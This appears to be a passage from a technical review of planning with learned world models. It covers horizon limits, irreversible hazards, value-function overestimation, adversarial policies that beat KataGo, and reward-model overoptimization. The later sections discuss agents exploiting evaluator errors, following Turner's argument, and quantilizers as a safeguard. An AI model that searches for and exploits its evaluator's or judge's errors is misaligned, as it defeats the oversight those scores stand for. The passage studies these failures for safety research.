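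Khorrambakht and colleagues compared WorldPlanner with other methods inside the world model, so that every method had the same starting positions. With its best reward model, WorldPlanner moved a T-shaped block to within 5 centimetres of its target from 92 of 100 starting positions, compared with 70% for a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. Because the test used the same model to find WorldPlanner's plans and to check whether they succeeded, the 92% falls under the guarantees about predicted trajectories set out earlier. For real runs on this task, the paper shows the arm following plans from three starting positions.

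Other results on learned proposals come from execution in simulators. *PRISM* (2026) used a learned guess about likely actions to set both the centre and the width of the planner's sampling. Success rose by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points in all twelve combinations of task and search size. Carrying out the guess without planning did worse on every task, so planning also contributed to the results. In Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar's experiments, a robot policy supplied the candidates, and success stopped improving beyond sixteen candidates.

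The data provide more protection when the search cannot leave them. *PILOT* (2026) uses a robot policy only to set CEM's initial mean. The search can then move wherever the world model predicts a lower cost, so it can correct a poor policy but also exploit the model. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a limit on the model's error for the first candidates a planner samples, but notes that the limit no longer applies directly once the planner adjusts its sampling. WorldPlanner's tree search uses only the sampler's proposals, but its MPC stage then adjusts the actions. *Back on Track* (2026) samples around an existing policy's action, which it says reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it.

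Familiar actions can also be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation. A sampler trained on recordings of an arm pushing blocks across an empty table will propose ordinary pushes, including ones that would hit the hand of someone reaching across.

### What short simulated tasks can and cannot show

Executing the rejected plans in a simulator shows their outcomes, which ordinary logs don't record. A single clear counterexample refutes the claim that the plan with the best predicted outcome will always have the best real outcome. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of audit on a task with a simulated cube.

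Success on an easy task is much less informative. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) replaced a trained predictor with an untrained one and found that the planner closed a door just as well when the camera image was clear. With simulated snow in the image, success fell from 28 of 30 attempts to none. Jia and colleagues found that a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90 tasks in RoboCasa, because most of them required little movement.

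The samples are too small to establish the low failure rates that safety requires. Even if a planner succeeded in all 144 episodes of a task, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to starting positions and goals drawn in the same way as in the test.

The planners used by Zhang and Li and by Jia and colleagues scored plans only by their predicted final state, so there was no guardrail to test. A ball that reached its goal counted as a success whatever it touched on the way. A direct test of LeCun's proposal would add a hard constraint on the whole path, execute the plans that the planner accepts, and count how many break the constraint in reality.

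Zhang and Li say the scores' ability to rank plans remains untested on a real robot. Real robots add sources of error, such as a camera placed so that the model cannot tell which way an action will move the arm. They also leave less time to search for a plan. V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, and the person at the table may move in that time.

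## Experiments on the horizon and on replanning

Many tasks take longer than a planner can practically simulate, so it has to aim at goals beyond the end of its rollouts. With a short horizon, it can fail even if its model is exact, as the car on its track did. Engineers who build learned planners usually accept a short horizon and rely on replanning to correct the plan along the way. Experiments from 2026 show that replanning helps when the agent can recover from its mistakes, but helps much less when the goal is too far away.

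Moving the goal farther away can also change why a planner fails. With the usual nearby goals on Push-T, most of DINO-WM's failures were search failures. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal, half of the failures were scoring failures.

### How far ahead a rollout can guide a choice

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar measured how far ahead rollouts remain useful. They used sixteen Metaworld tasks, such as closing a drawer or opening a window, which a scripted expert completes in 16 to 53 steps. Their world models used five visual encoders that other groups had trained on images or video. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only the part that predicts the effects of actions.

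At various points in the expert's demonstrations, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. The target was the state s* that the expert reached L steps later. The model rolled out each sequence for H steps and scored it by the closest that any predicted state came to the target:

$$
\text{score}(a)=\min_{1\le k\le H}\bigl[\,1-\cos(\hat s_k,\,s^*)\,\bigr].
$$

They counted a target distance as usable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. With five-step rollouts, the usable distance was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while a typical task takes about 33 steps.

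Results were similar on recordings of a real robot, where the usable distance over 2,958 episodes was between zero and five recorded frames. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions when the target was one frame ahead, but was close to chance at ten frames. These recordings differ from the ones Meta trained it on, so it may do better on a robot it was trained on.

A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same usable distance. Training the predictor on its own outputs over five steps raised the distance from five to ten, and training over twenty steps did not raise it further. The table gives the percentage of random sequences that scored better than the expert's, for the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder on four tasks with doors and drawers, where chance is 50%.

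| Rollout length H | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the drawer-closing task, five-step rollouts towards a target 20 steps ahead ranked about 75% of the random action sequences above the expert's, which is worse than guessing.

The zeros in the table are partly due to comparing the expert with random movements, which rarely achieve anything. When Alrasheed and colleagues used slightly altered copies of the expert's actions instead, about 12% of them beat the expert at 20 steps, even with a rollout that reached the target. With smaller alterations, 25% did. A planner's final candidates also tend to resemble each other, so these figures are probably more representative of planning than the zeros are.

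### The same planner with a perfect model

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether prediction errors caused the limit by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. They also replaced the distance between encoded images with the true distance of the hand, gripper and object from their target state. The planner still looked five steps ahead and replanned after every step.

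This planner succeeded in 92% of 320 episodes when the target was five steps ahead on the expert's route, and in 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. With the nearer target, it solved every episode that it solved with the farther one, and 165 more. Planning with the learned model succeeded in 40% of episodes with the farther target, almost the same as planning with the simulator. Better prediction alone would therefore not have solved most of the episodes that failed.

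One reason is that a distance score favours plans that get closer to the target straight away, while progress may require a detour. Suppose a robot stands against a long wall, its goal is one metre away on the other side, and the only door is four metres along the wall. The robot moves 20 centimetres per step and plans five steps ahead. Walking towards the door for five steps would put it 1.41 metres from the goal, so the planner keeps the robot where it is. Replanning doesn't help, because the next observation shows the same wall and distances. A plan through the door scores better than standing still only if the rollout is at least 36 steps long.

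*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) shows that successful trajectories often move away from the goal first. In Push-T, the pusher often has to make such a detour around the block before it can push the block the right way.

But the Metaworld demonstrations had few detours, and the distance to the target fell almost steadily. The trouble there was that all the candidate plans scored about the same. In one task, the best random candidate scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% below it when the target was twenty steps ahead. With differences that small, a slight prediction error can determine which plan the agent picks.

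Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found the same weakness without running a planner. They linked recorded frames into a map of possible moves and picked pairs of neighbouring states, one closer to the goal along the map. In a maze, the distance between encoded images identified the closer state almost every time when the pair was next to the goal, but only 59% of the time when it was six moves away, where chance would give 50%. Raw pixels and a video-trained encoder lost accuracy at the same rate, so a better encoder may not fix this.

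A different score may help. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner that scores plans by this distance can pick the wrong actions even when the world model has encoded what the task requires. The paper also tested scoring plans by a learned estimate of whether the agent can reach the goal. According to Zhang and Li, this estimate correctly ranked candidates that the distance misranked. This held for two world models, including LeWorldModel, a small model that learns directly from camera images. On Push-T, the new score improved the ranking more clearly than it improved the success rate.

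### Longer rollouts and nearer targets

Alrasheed and colleagues then let their learned planner control the simulated robot from start to finish. The planner's target was an image of the completed task, except in the last row of the table.

| Rollout length | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none after the first | completed task | 23% |
| 5 | every step | completed task | 30% |
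| 30 | none after the first | completed task | 36% |
| 30, with a smaller search | every step | completed task | 47% |
| 30, with the full search | every step | completed task | 52% |
| 5 | every step | expert's state five steps ahead | 76% |

The smaller search in the fourth row uses the same amount of computation as the five-step planner. Replanning from new observations added 7 percentage points with the short rollout and 16 with the long one. A new observation corrects the planner's estimate of where the robot is, but the planner still has to compare plans by a score that barely differs between them. On three tasks that the planner always failed, a search ten times as large solved none of 60 episodes.

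The nearby targets in the last row came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot would not have on a new task. These targets were not enough on their own, since in a related test a planner with similar targets but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

Sakib and colleagues obtained nearby targets without an expert by finding the shortest route to the goal on their map of recorded frames. The planner aimed at a frame a few moves along that route. For goals 200 steps away in a maze, success rose from 13% to 85%, and for goals 150 steps away in Push-T it rose from 5% to 71%. Doubling the horizon did not help in the maze, where success was 12%, because the longer rollout still covered only 50 of the 200 steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) instead describes using a coarser world model to plan subgoals for a finer one, much as in LeCun's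 example of the trip to Paris.

Subgoals solve only part of the safety problem. A route taken from recordings doesn't include a person who has since stepped into it, so the planner has to detect that person within its own short rollout, and by then the machine may be moving too fast to stop.

World models can also help over a short range without supplying plans. Alrasheed and colleagues took π₀, a robot policy that turns images and a written instruction directly into actions, and sampled eight proposals from it at each step. They used the world model to pick the one that came closest to an expert subgoal. Success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and it did not fall on any task. On the seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, choosing with the world model achieved 82% of the gain from choosing with the simulator. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success rose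 only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because almost none of the policy's proposals were good.

### The cost of looking further

Even if short rollouts cause these failures, imagining all the way to the goal may not fix them, because a longer plan has more actions to choose and is therefore harder to find. Psenka, LeCun and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on Push-T without replanning. It solved 61.4% of the tasks with plans of 40 steps, 30.2% with 50 steps and 2.8% with 80 steps. They counted a task as solved if the plan reached the goal inside the world model, so errors in the model's predictions cannot explain the decline. Their own gradient-based planner solved only 10.4% at 80 steps.

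A long rollout can also lose the information that a guardrail needs. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested a classifier that detects obstacles from a world model's internal states. Its AUROC was 0.85 when the states drew on real observations, but fell to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. Without extra information about where the obstacles were, the agent avoided none of them. Disagreement within the planner's ensemble identified obstacles no better than chance. For this agent, a longer horizon would have extended the guardrail check to states that held less and less information about obstacles.

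### Scoring actions that the agent never takes

An MPC planner usually predicts more steps than it executes. If it scores only the last of H predicted states but replans after K actions, with K less than H, the score depends on a state that the agent may never reach.

As with the growing prize, this can stall an agent even when every plan is perfect. Suppose a ball is two steps from its goal, and the planner looks five steps ahead and carries out two actions before replanning. "Move twice, then wait three times" and "wait three times, then move twice" both end at the goal, so they score the same. If the planner picks the second plan, the ball waits for two steps. The planner then faces the same choice again, so the ball may never move.

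Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, tested this in planners of the LeWorldModel type. With C for the cost, they compared three ways to score a plan:

$$
\underbrace{C(\hat s_H)}_{\text{last imagined state}},\qquad
\underbrace{C(\hat s_K)}_{\text{last committed state}},\qquad
\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{k} C(\hat s_k)}_{\text{running cost}} .
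$$

Scoring the last committed state restored performance on Push-T and the two-room task, and using a running cost substantially restored it on the broader set of standard tasks. The fault was in which state the planner scored, but a developer who saw only the original results could have blamed the world model.

Neither change was enough for navigation tasks where the direct route is misleading. In a two-room task with a distant door, the best planner of this kind reached 26.5%, even with a learned value added to the score. Planners that received waypoints and used a separate controller to move between them reached 78.8% to 92.7%. A simple method that retrieved the nearest stored example also did well, so some of that gain may come from the recordings. One would expect this failure from the example of the robot at the wall. Scoring only the committed actions prevents stalling, but it also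 shortens the horizon over which the planner evaluates plans.

### What replanning can repair

There is good evidence, including the PointMaze tests by Zhang and Li, that replanning helps when the target is within reach and the agent can recover from errors. Replanning also helps systems without a learned world model. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by code that a vision-language model writes. The arm completed 35.1% of its tasks when the model rewrote the code every 50 steps, but its success rate was close to zero when a single program ran for the whole episode.

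How often an agent needs to replan depends on its training data. *Planning as Descent* (2025) compares two versions of a planner. The version trained on varied and often clumsy behaviour succeeded 98% of the time when it replanned after every step and 90% when it replanned after every fourth. The version trained only on narrow expert demonstrations succeeded 64% of the time when it replanned after every fourth step and 10% when it replanned after every sixteenth. Expert demonstrations contain few examples of going wrong and recovering, so a small deviation can take the agent into situations its training data doesn't cover. Frequent replanning keeps such deviations small, but it makes the agent depend on getting a new observation in time.

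All these tasks give the agent a second chance.

### Mistakes that replanning cannot undo

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which one bad outcome ends the attempt. In the main example, an agent can cross thin ice to its goal in 10 moves or go around in 20. On the ice, it falls through half the time and is then stuck until the episode ends at move 50. The crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 moves on average, so the detour is better.

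A planner with an ordinary world model may cross anyway because of how developers train such models. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the real next state. When the outcome is random, the prediction that does this best is the average of the possible outcomes. If the agent falls with probability p, the model learns to predict

$$
\hat s=(1-p)\,s_{\text{crossed}}+p\,s_{\text{fallen}},
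$$

a state that never occurs. This can also defeat a hard guardrail. Suppose one number in the state is 1 when the agent has fallen and 0 otherwise, and the guardrail rejects any plan that takes it above 0.5. If the agent has a 30% chance of falling, the model predicts 0.3, and the plan passes.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner cannot avoid this problem through a better score, more search or more frequent replanning if it has only the average effect of each action. Their proof compares a world where the ice is dangerous with one where crossing is safe and always leads to the exact average of the dangerous world's "crossed" and "fallen" states. The planner has the same information in both worlds before its first move, so it crosses with the same probability q in both. With the numbers above, it wastes an average of 10(1 − q) moves in the safe world and 10q in the dangerous one,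 so the two losses add up to 10 for any q. Replanning after the first move is too late because the agent may already have fallen.

Their remedy, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), leaves the world model unchanged and adds three parts to the planner.

- A small network turns each prediction into several random samples of what might happen. Its training rewards samples for being close to the real outcome and for being spread out, so that they cover both crossing and falling. The planner rolls out eight futures for each plan.
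- A learned time-to-goal d replaces the distance between encoded images. Training pushes d up between random pairs of states but keeps it to about 1 between states one move apart. Falling takes one move, so the time from the ice into the water is short. No recording shows an agent climbing out, so nothing keeps the time in the other direction from growing. The network therefore learns which outcomes are irreversible without anyone labelling them.
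- Each plan can branch. The planner prepares a second continuation and may switch to it depending on what the agent will have observed by then. This gives value to looking first, for instance by checking a switch that shows which of two doors is locked.

With N sampled futures, the planner minimises

$$
V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{H}\min\bigl(d(\hat s_k^{(i)},s_{\text{goal}}),\,1\bigr)+d(\hat s_H^{(i)},s_{\text{goal}})\right],
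$$

which counts the moves each future spends on the way during the plan, plus those still needed afterwards.

The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of CoLaP and a planner that uses the same learned time-to-goal but only a single predicted future. Both replan after every two moves. Each hazard ends the attempt in about half of typical crossings. The success rates with the hazard on come from 200 episodes.

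| Task | One future, hazard off | One future, hazard on | CoLaP, hazard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 100 | 77.5 | 99.5 |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 100 | 57.5 | 83.5 |
| Arm breaks on a patch | 99.5 | 69.0 | 90.5 |
| Arm breaks on a thinner patch | 100 | 67.5 | 92.0 |
| Pusher can fall into a pit | 50.5 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Block can fall into a pit | 19.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Cube can fall into a hole | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

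In the first four tasks, the single-future planner almost never failed without the hazard, so the hazard caused nearly all its failures. Randomness alone did not cause them. In a control task where random pushes moved the agent but it could always recover, replanning was enough for the same planner to reach the goal in every episode, although it had not been enough for the ice.

More search did little to make up for predictions that left out the risk of failure. Chowdhury and colleagues gave the single-future planner 20 to 22 times as many samples, so that it took as long to plan as CoLaP. Its average success over four tasks rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for CoLaP. They also used a classifier to check the model's predictions at moments when the agent was about to fall. On average, the classifier labelled the single prediction as "not fallen".

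Sampling futures was not enough on its own either. On the first four tasks, sampling eight futures and scoring them with the ordinary distance score averaged 61.9%, and adding the learned time-to-goal raised this to 88.9%. A time-to-goal that was the same in both directions reached only 61.1%, because it treated a fall as one move away from safety. Branching added only 2.5 points on these tasks, where the agent gets no warning before it falls.

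The planner did badly on the last three tasks in the table, which involve moving objects, even without the hazard. In the task where the block can fall into a pit, the safe route first takes the pusher away from its goal position. The planner looks only five moves ahead, so it rarely completes that route. LeWorldModel's own planner, which pushes the block straight across the pit, did better, at 37.5%.

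CoLaP also minimises expected time, so any guarantee applies only to the average. If the way around the ice took 35 moves instead of 20, the crossing would have the lower expected time, and even a perfect version of CoLaP would send the agent over the ice, where it would fall half the time. A hard constraint on the sampled futures would be stricter, but eight samples would miss an outcome with a 5% chance about two-thirds of the time.

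The method also has to learn about accidents from recordings of them, which nobody can collect on purpose for an arm that works next to people. The arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of the recorded episodes for its two tasks, and Chowdhury and colleagues used the simulator's record of the agent's position to show the sampler more of the risky moments.

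## Learned value functions and judges as the score

CoLaP's learned time-to-goal is a kind of value function, a trained estimate of how well things will go after a given state. Many planners add such an estimate at the end of each rollout, so that a search only a few steps deep takes some account of what happens much later. Others use a judge, a trained model that rates the imagined outcome. Either way, the planner ranks plans by the output of a network that may be wrong about exactly the outcomes the search finds.

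### The value at the end of a plan

TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, learns a world model and a value function together. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, write its score as the predicted rewards during the plan plus the estimated value of the state where the plan ends:

$$
\hat G=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r(\hat s_k,a_k)+\gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat s_H).
$$

Here a higher score is better, and the factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2 samples 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, but that each rollout is only three steps long.

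With so short a horizon, most of a plan's score comes from the value function. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so a perfect future is worth 100 points. The first three steps contribute 2.97 points and the value function supplies the other 97.03. If one plan earns all three points and another earns none, but both end in states really worth 100, the planner should pick the first. It will pick the second if the value function overrates that plan's last state by 3.1 points.

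When MuZero's tree search reaches a new position, a trained network estimates the position's value, and the search averages these estimates to rate the moves that lead there.

Values can be more useful to a planner than accurate predictions of the next state. *VPFlow* (2026) compared a world model trained to predict values with one trained to predict its own next internal state. The state predictor's next-state error was between ten million and a hundred million times smaller, but planning with it succeeded less often, at 28.0% versus 78.4% on one dataset and zero versus 79.2% on another. On the second dataset, its encoder had learned a description of the scene that was trivial to predict but useless for planning. The state predictor had none of the safeguards that other designs include against this kind of collapse, so a better-built one might have done well.

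A learned value sits where control engineers put a terminal cost, but it lacks the property that made their proof work. In terms of rewards, that property requires every state s in the terminal set Ω to have an action ā that keeps the system in Ω and satisfies

$$
\hat V(s)\;\le\; r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\,\hat V(f(s,\bar a)).
$$

A value function with this property never exceeds the return the agent can collect by continuing from s. If the model is exact, every plan ends in Ω, and the values are bounded, then the shifted-plan argument guarantees that the real return is at least as high as the first plan's score. Training only brings the two sides of the condition closer together on average over the data. A single state with an estimated value of 103, from which no agent can earn more than 100, breaks the guarantee.

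Even a perfect value function would not fully replace a terminal condition. The terminal condition for the car on its track forbids plans that leave the car unable to stop. A value function only gives such plans a lower value, and enough reward elsewhere can make up for that.

### States that the planner avoids

Lin and colleagues measured how far TD-MPC2's values were from the truth. They compared each estimate with the average return over 100 real episodes.

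| Simulated task | Numbers to control per step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the last task, the network predicted about 23 times the real return, and further training did not eliminate the overestimate.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner and a fast policy network that trains alongside the value network. The value network estimates the policy network's return, but the planner chooses the actions and so determines the data. When the policy network would choose actions that the planner wouldn't, there are no data to correct errors in their estimated values.

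Their small example shows how good planning can preserve a mistake that later misleads the planner. It has two end states, one of which the value network overrates. A planner that looks one step ahead and starts on the left finds the real reward of 10 and takes it every time. It never visits the overrated state, so the error stays. When the planner starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state. An agent without look-ahead would have gone straight to the overrated state, received less reward than predicted and corrected the value.

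Theory offers little reassurance about errors of this size. Lin and colleagues bound the planner's shortfall by a sum of terms, and the term for the value function multiplies its largest error by

$$
\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\cdot\frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
$$

For γ = 0.99 and three steps of look-ahead, this factor is about 1.3 million. If an agent can earn at most 100 points, the bound guarantees nothing unless the value network is accurate to within 0.00008 points in every state. Planners do much better than the bound in practice, but the proof doesn't explain why.

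Several methods bring the learned values closer to what the planner does. Lin and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy network near the actions in the planner's data. The term takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly improves performance, especially on humanoids. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains the policy network to imitate the planner, so that the value network estimates the return of a stronger policy. Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty where several value networks disagree and refine five plans from the policy network by gradient ascent. Their planner can outperform TD-MPC2's while using 15 model evaluations per decision instead of 9,216. All three papers report better average performance, but none of the methods limits the error at the particular state where a chosen plan ends.

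### An exact model with untrained values

In offline learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Many methods train a world model on these and then use short rollouts, like those of Janner and colleagues, to train a policy and a value function. The methods' developers blamed failures on errors in the model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The existing methods then failed completely on most tasks.

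The cause is a set of states that the agent can reach only in the last step of a rollout. Suppose the recordings show a robot at positions between 0 and 10 metres, and each rollout allows five steps of one metre. The robot can get to 15 metres, but only on the fifth step, so it never tries an action from there. Training still uses the value at 15 to update the value at 14:

$$
\hat V(14)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\hat V(15).
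$$

If every real reward is zero but the untrained network happens to output 50 for position 15, training sets the value at 14 to 49.5 and the value at 10 to about 47.5. The policy learns to head for 15 metres, where there is no reward. In a neural network, raising the value at 14 also tends to raise the value at 15, so the estimates can keep climbing.

Sims and colleagues found such an explosion on a standard benchmark. Errors in the predicted rewards did not cause it, because those rewards would have had to be around a hundred million and they stayed below 10. In a simple test environment, correcting the values at the edge states alone was enough to repair learning. The older methods had worked because they penalised uncertainty about the model, which as a side effect discouraged the agent from seeking edge states. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. Sims and colleagues'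 own method uses deliberately pessimistic values and keeps working when the model is exact.

These methods train a policy in advance and do not plan when the agent acts. But a planner that used the same value function to score the ends of its rollouts would favour the same states, even with a better world model.

One could instead use the planner to find the errors and then train on them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this for world models by running the planner, correcting the trajectories it produces and retraining the model on them. Researchers have tested the limits of this kind of repair in the board game Go.

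### Superhuman Go programs and unusual play

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, has an exact world model, since the rules of Go determine the position after every move. It also searches deeply, building a tree of possible continuations and using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate each side's chance of winning. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the search evaluates. KataGo was still not very hard to trick, so exact predictions and a deep search are not enough for reliable decisions.

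Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, an unusual shape, and then capturing the ring. For most of each such game, KataGo's network predicted with over 99% confidence that KataGo would win, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

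More search helped, but it could not fully make up for the network's mistake. The search follows each sequence of moves exactly until it stops, then uses the network's estimate of the resulting position. The network also steers the search towards moves it rates as promising. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, evaluating more of those positions mostly repeats the error.

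KataGo's developer explains the blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. The program learned by playing against itself, but such rings rarely arise in those games, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to the rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) found a similar failure on a different pattern. A network rated one position 0.99 for White, close to the maximum, when it should have favoured Black. The paper suggests the pattern was too rare in the training data.

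From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired networks and tried two more defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows the results, with a different attacker for most of the networks.

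| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

After nine rounds of attack and repair, the network usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The differences between the old and new attacks look subtle to humans. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of network, and found the same weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates that program just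 short of superhuman.

Tseng and colleagues found another flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. According to KataGo's developer, the network ignores a rule about repeated positions that almost never matters, even in the one shape where the rule decides the game. This flaw is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the one with the rings.

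According to KataGo's training site, the program moved to transformer networks for its self-play in August 2026. These are stronger than the older networks, but the earlier transformer's losses suggest that the change won't remove the blind spot. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone handicap and apparently won by ordinary play, so the match is not evidence about the rings.

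The high win rates depend on an opponent trained to find the flaw. A robot handling cups and tables has no such opponent, so it might work for years with an equally bad value function without reaching a situation that exposes the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had likewise used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaw. A long record of good performance is therefore weak evidence about how a planner behaves in rare situations. A robot that works among people may also meet someone who tries to trick it.

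### Judges of imagined outcomes

For many tasks nobody can write down a reward, so developers train a judge to supply one. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated racing car, without letting the car have accidents during training. They first train a world model on recorded drives. A person then spends a few minutes driving, and crashing, inside the world model. The person compares pairs of clips from these imagined drives and says which is better and whether safety was the reason.

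A reward model r̂ learns from the answers. If R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards it gives to two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$
p=\frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}.
$$

Training brings p close to a label μ. In one suggested scheme, μ is 0.75 if the person just likes the first clip better and 1 if the second clip is unsafe. To match a label of 0.75, R₀ and R₁ must differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference makes p exactly 1, so training on the safety label pushes the rewards as far apart as it can. The car then uses MPC with the world model and the reward model.

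Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such reasons can make the car significantly safer in the respects the person names, though performance or other aspects of safety may get worse. The result is still a soft penalty, so the planner can choose a shortcut across the grass if it gains enough new track. The planner picks from random sequences of sensible actions, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than a search that keeps refining its best candidates.

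A vision-language model can judge outcomes without any new training, as in the World-In-World tests, where it chose between generated videos of several plans. It can recognise many things that nobody has written a scoring rule for, but it can detect an accident only if the generated video shows it. A judge that picked the sharper of Kim and colleagues' two videos would have chosen the plan that missed its target.

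Selecting harder by a learned score can make the real outcome worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, let a small one choose the best of n answers, and checked the choice with the large one. The true score followed the curve

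$$
R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}},
$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from ordinary ones. The true score rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. If the peak is at 100 candidates, choosing from 9,000 gives up about a quarter of the improvement.

The curve comes from text and single-round selection, so its numbers don't transfer to robots. But the pattern has also appeared in planners, for example with Zhang and Li's new scorer for PointMaze. Pham and Bera add that this can happen even when a search stays within the training data, if the search concentrates on errors that are rare in that data.

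### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

In posts from late 2022, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner used this problem to argue against a whole class of designs. Suppose an evaluator gives plan p the rating E(p) = V(p) + ε(p), where V is the plan's true worth and ε is the evaluator's error. An agent that searches for the highest E can find it through a large ε as well as a large V. V is limited even for good plans, but a large enough space of plans will probably contain some that the evaluator overrates enormously, and a strong enough search will find them.

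This goes further than the optimizer's curse, in which the top-scoring option benefits from errors by luck. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about finding plans that its mental model of the mother would rate highly. The two behave alike while they choose among ordinary plans, but as the second child gets cleverer, its incentive to find plans that exploit gaps in the mother's judgement grows. Turner concludes that designers should aim for an agent like the first child rather than hope to build an evaluator that withstands the second.

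One reply is that the first child also has to judge its plans, and its judgement has gaps too. Turner answers that an agent that cares about the work itself has no reason to look for those gaps, and can avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it. An MPC planner can't do this, because it follows only the score. But it also doesn't understand its judge and can't devise a way to deceive it, so for today's planners the argument depends only on how wide the search is and how large the evaluator's errors are. The Go results show that a search for such errors can succeed even against a very capable network.

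Another answer is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It draws plans from a trusted source, such as recordings of careful people, and picks at random from the top fraction q by score. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source, so for any kind of harm,

$$
\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}]\;\le\;\frac1q\;\mathbb E_{\text{source}}[\text{harm}].
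$$

If one in 10,000 of the source's plans injures someone and q is 1%, at most one in 100 chosen plans does, however badly the evaluator errs. But the method also keeps the agent from doing much better than the source's best plans, and the bound is useful only if the source rarely produces harmful plans in the situation at hand.

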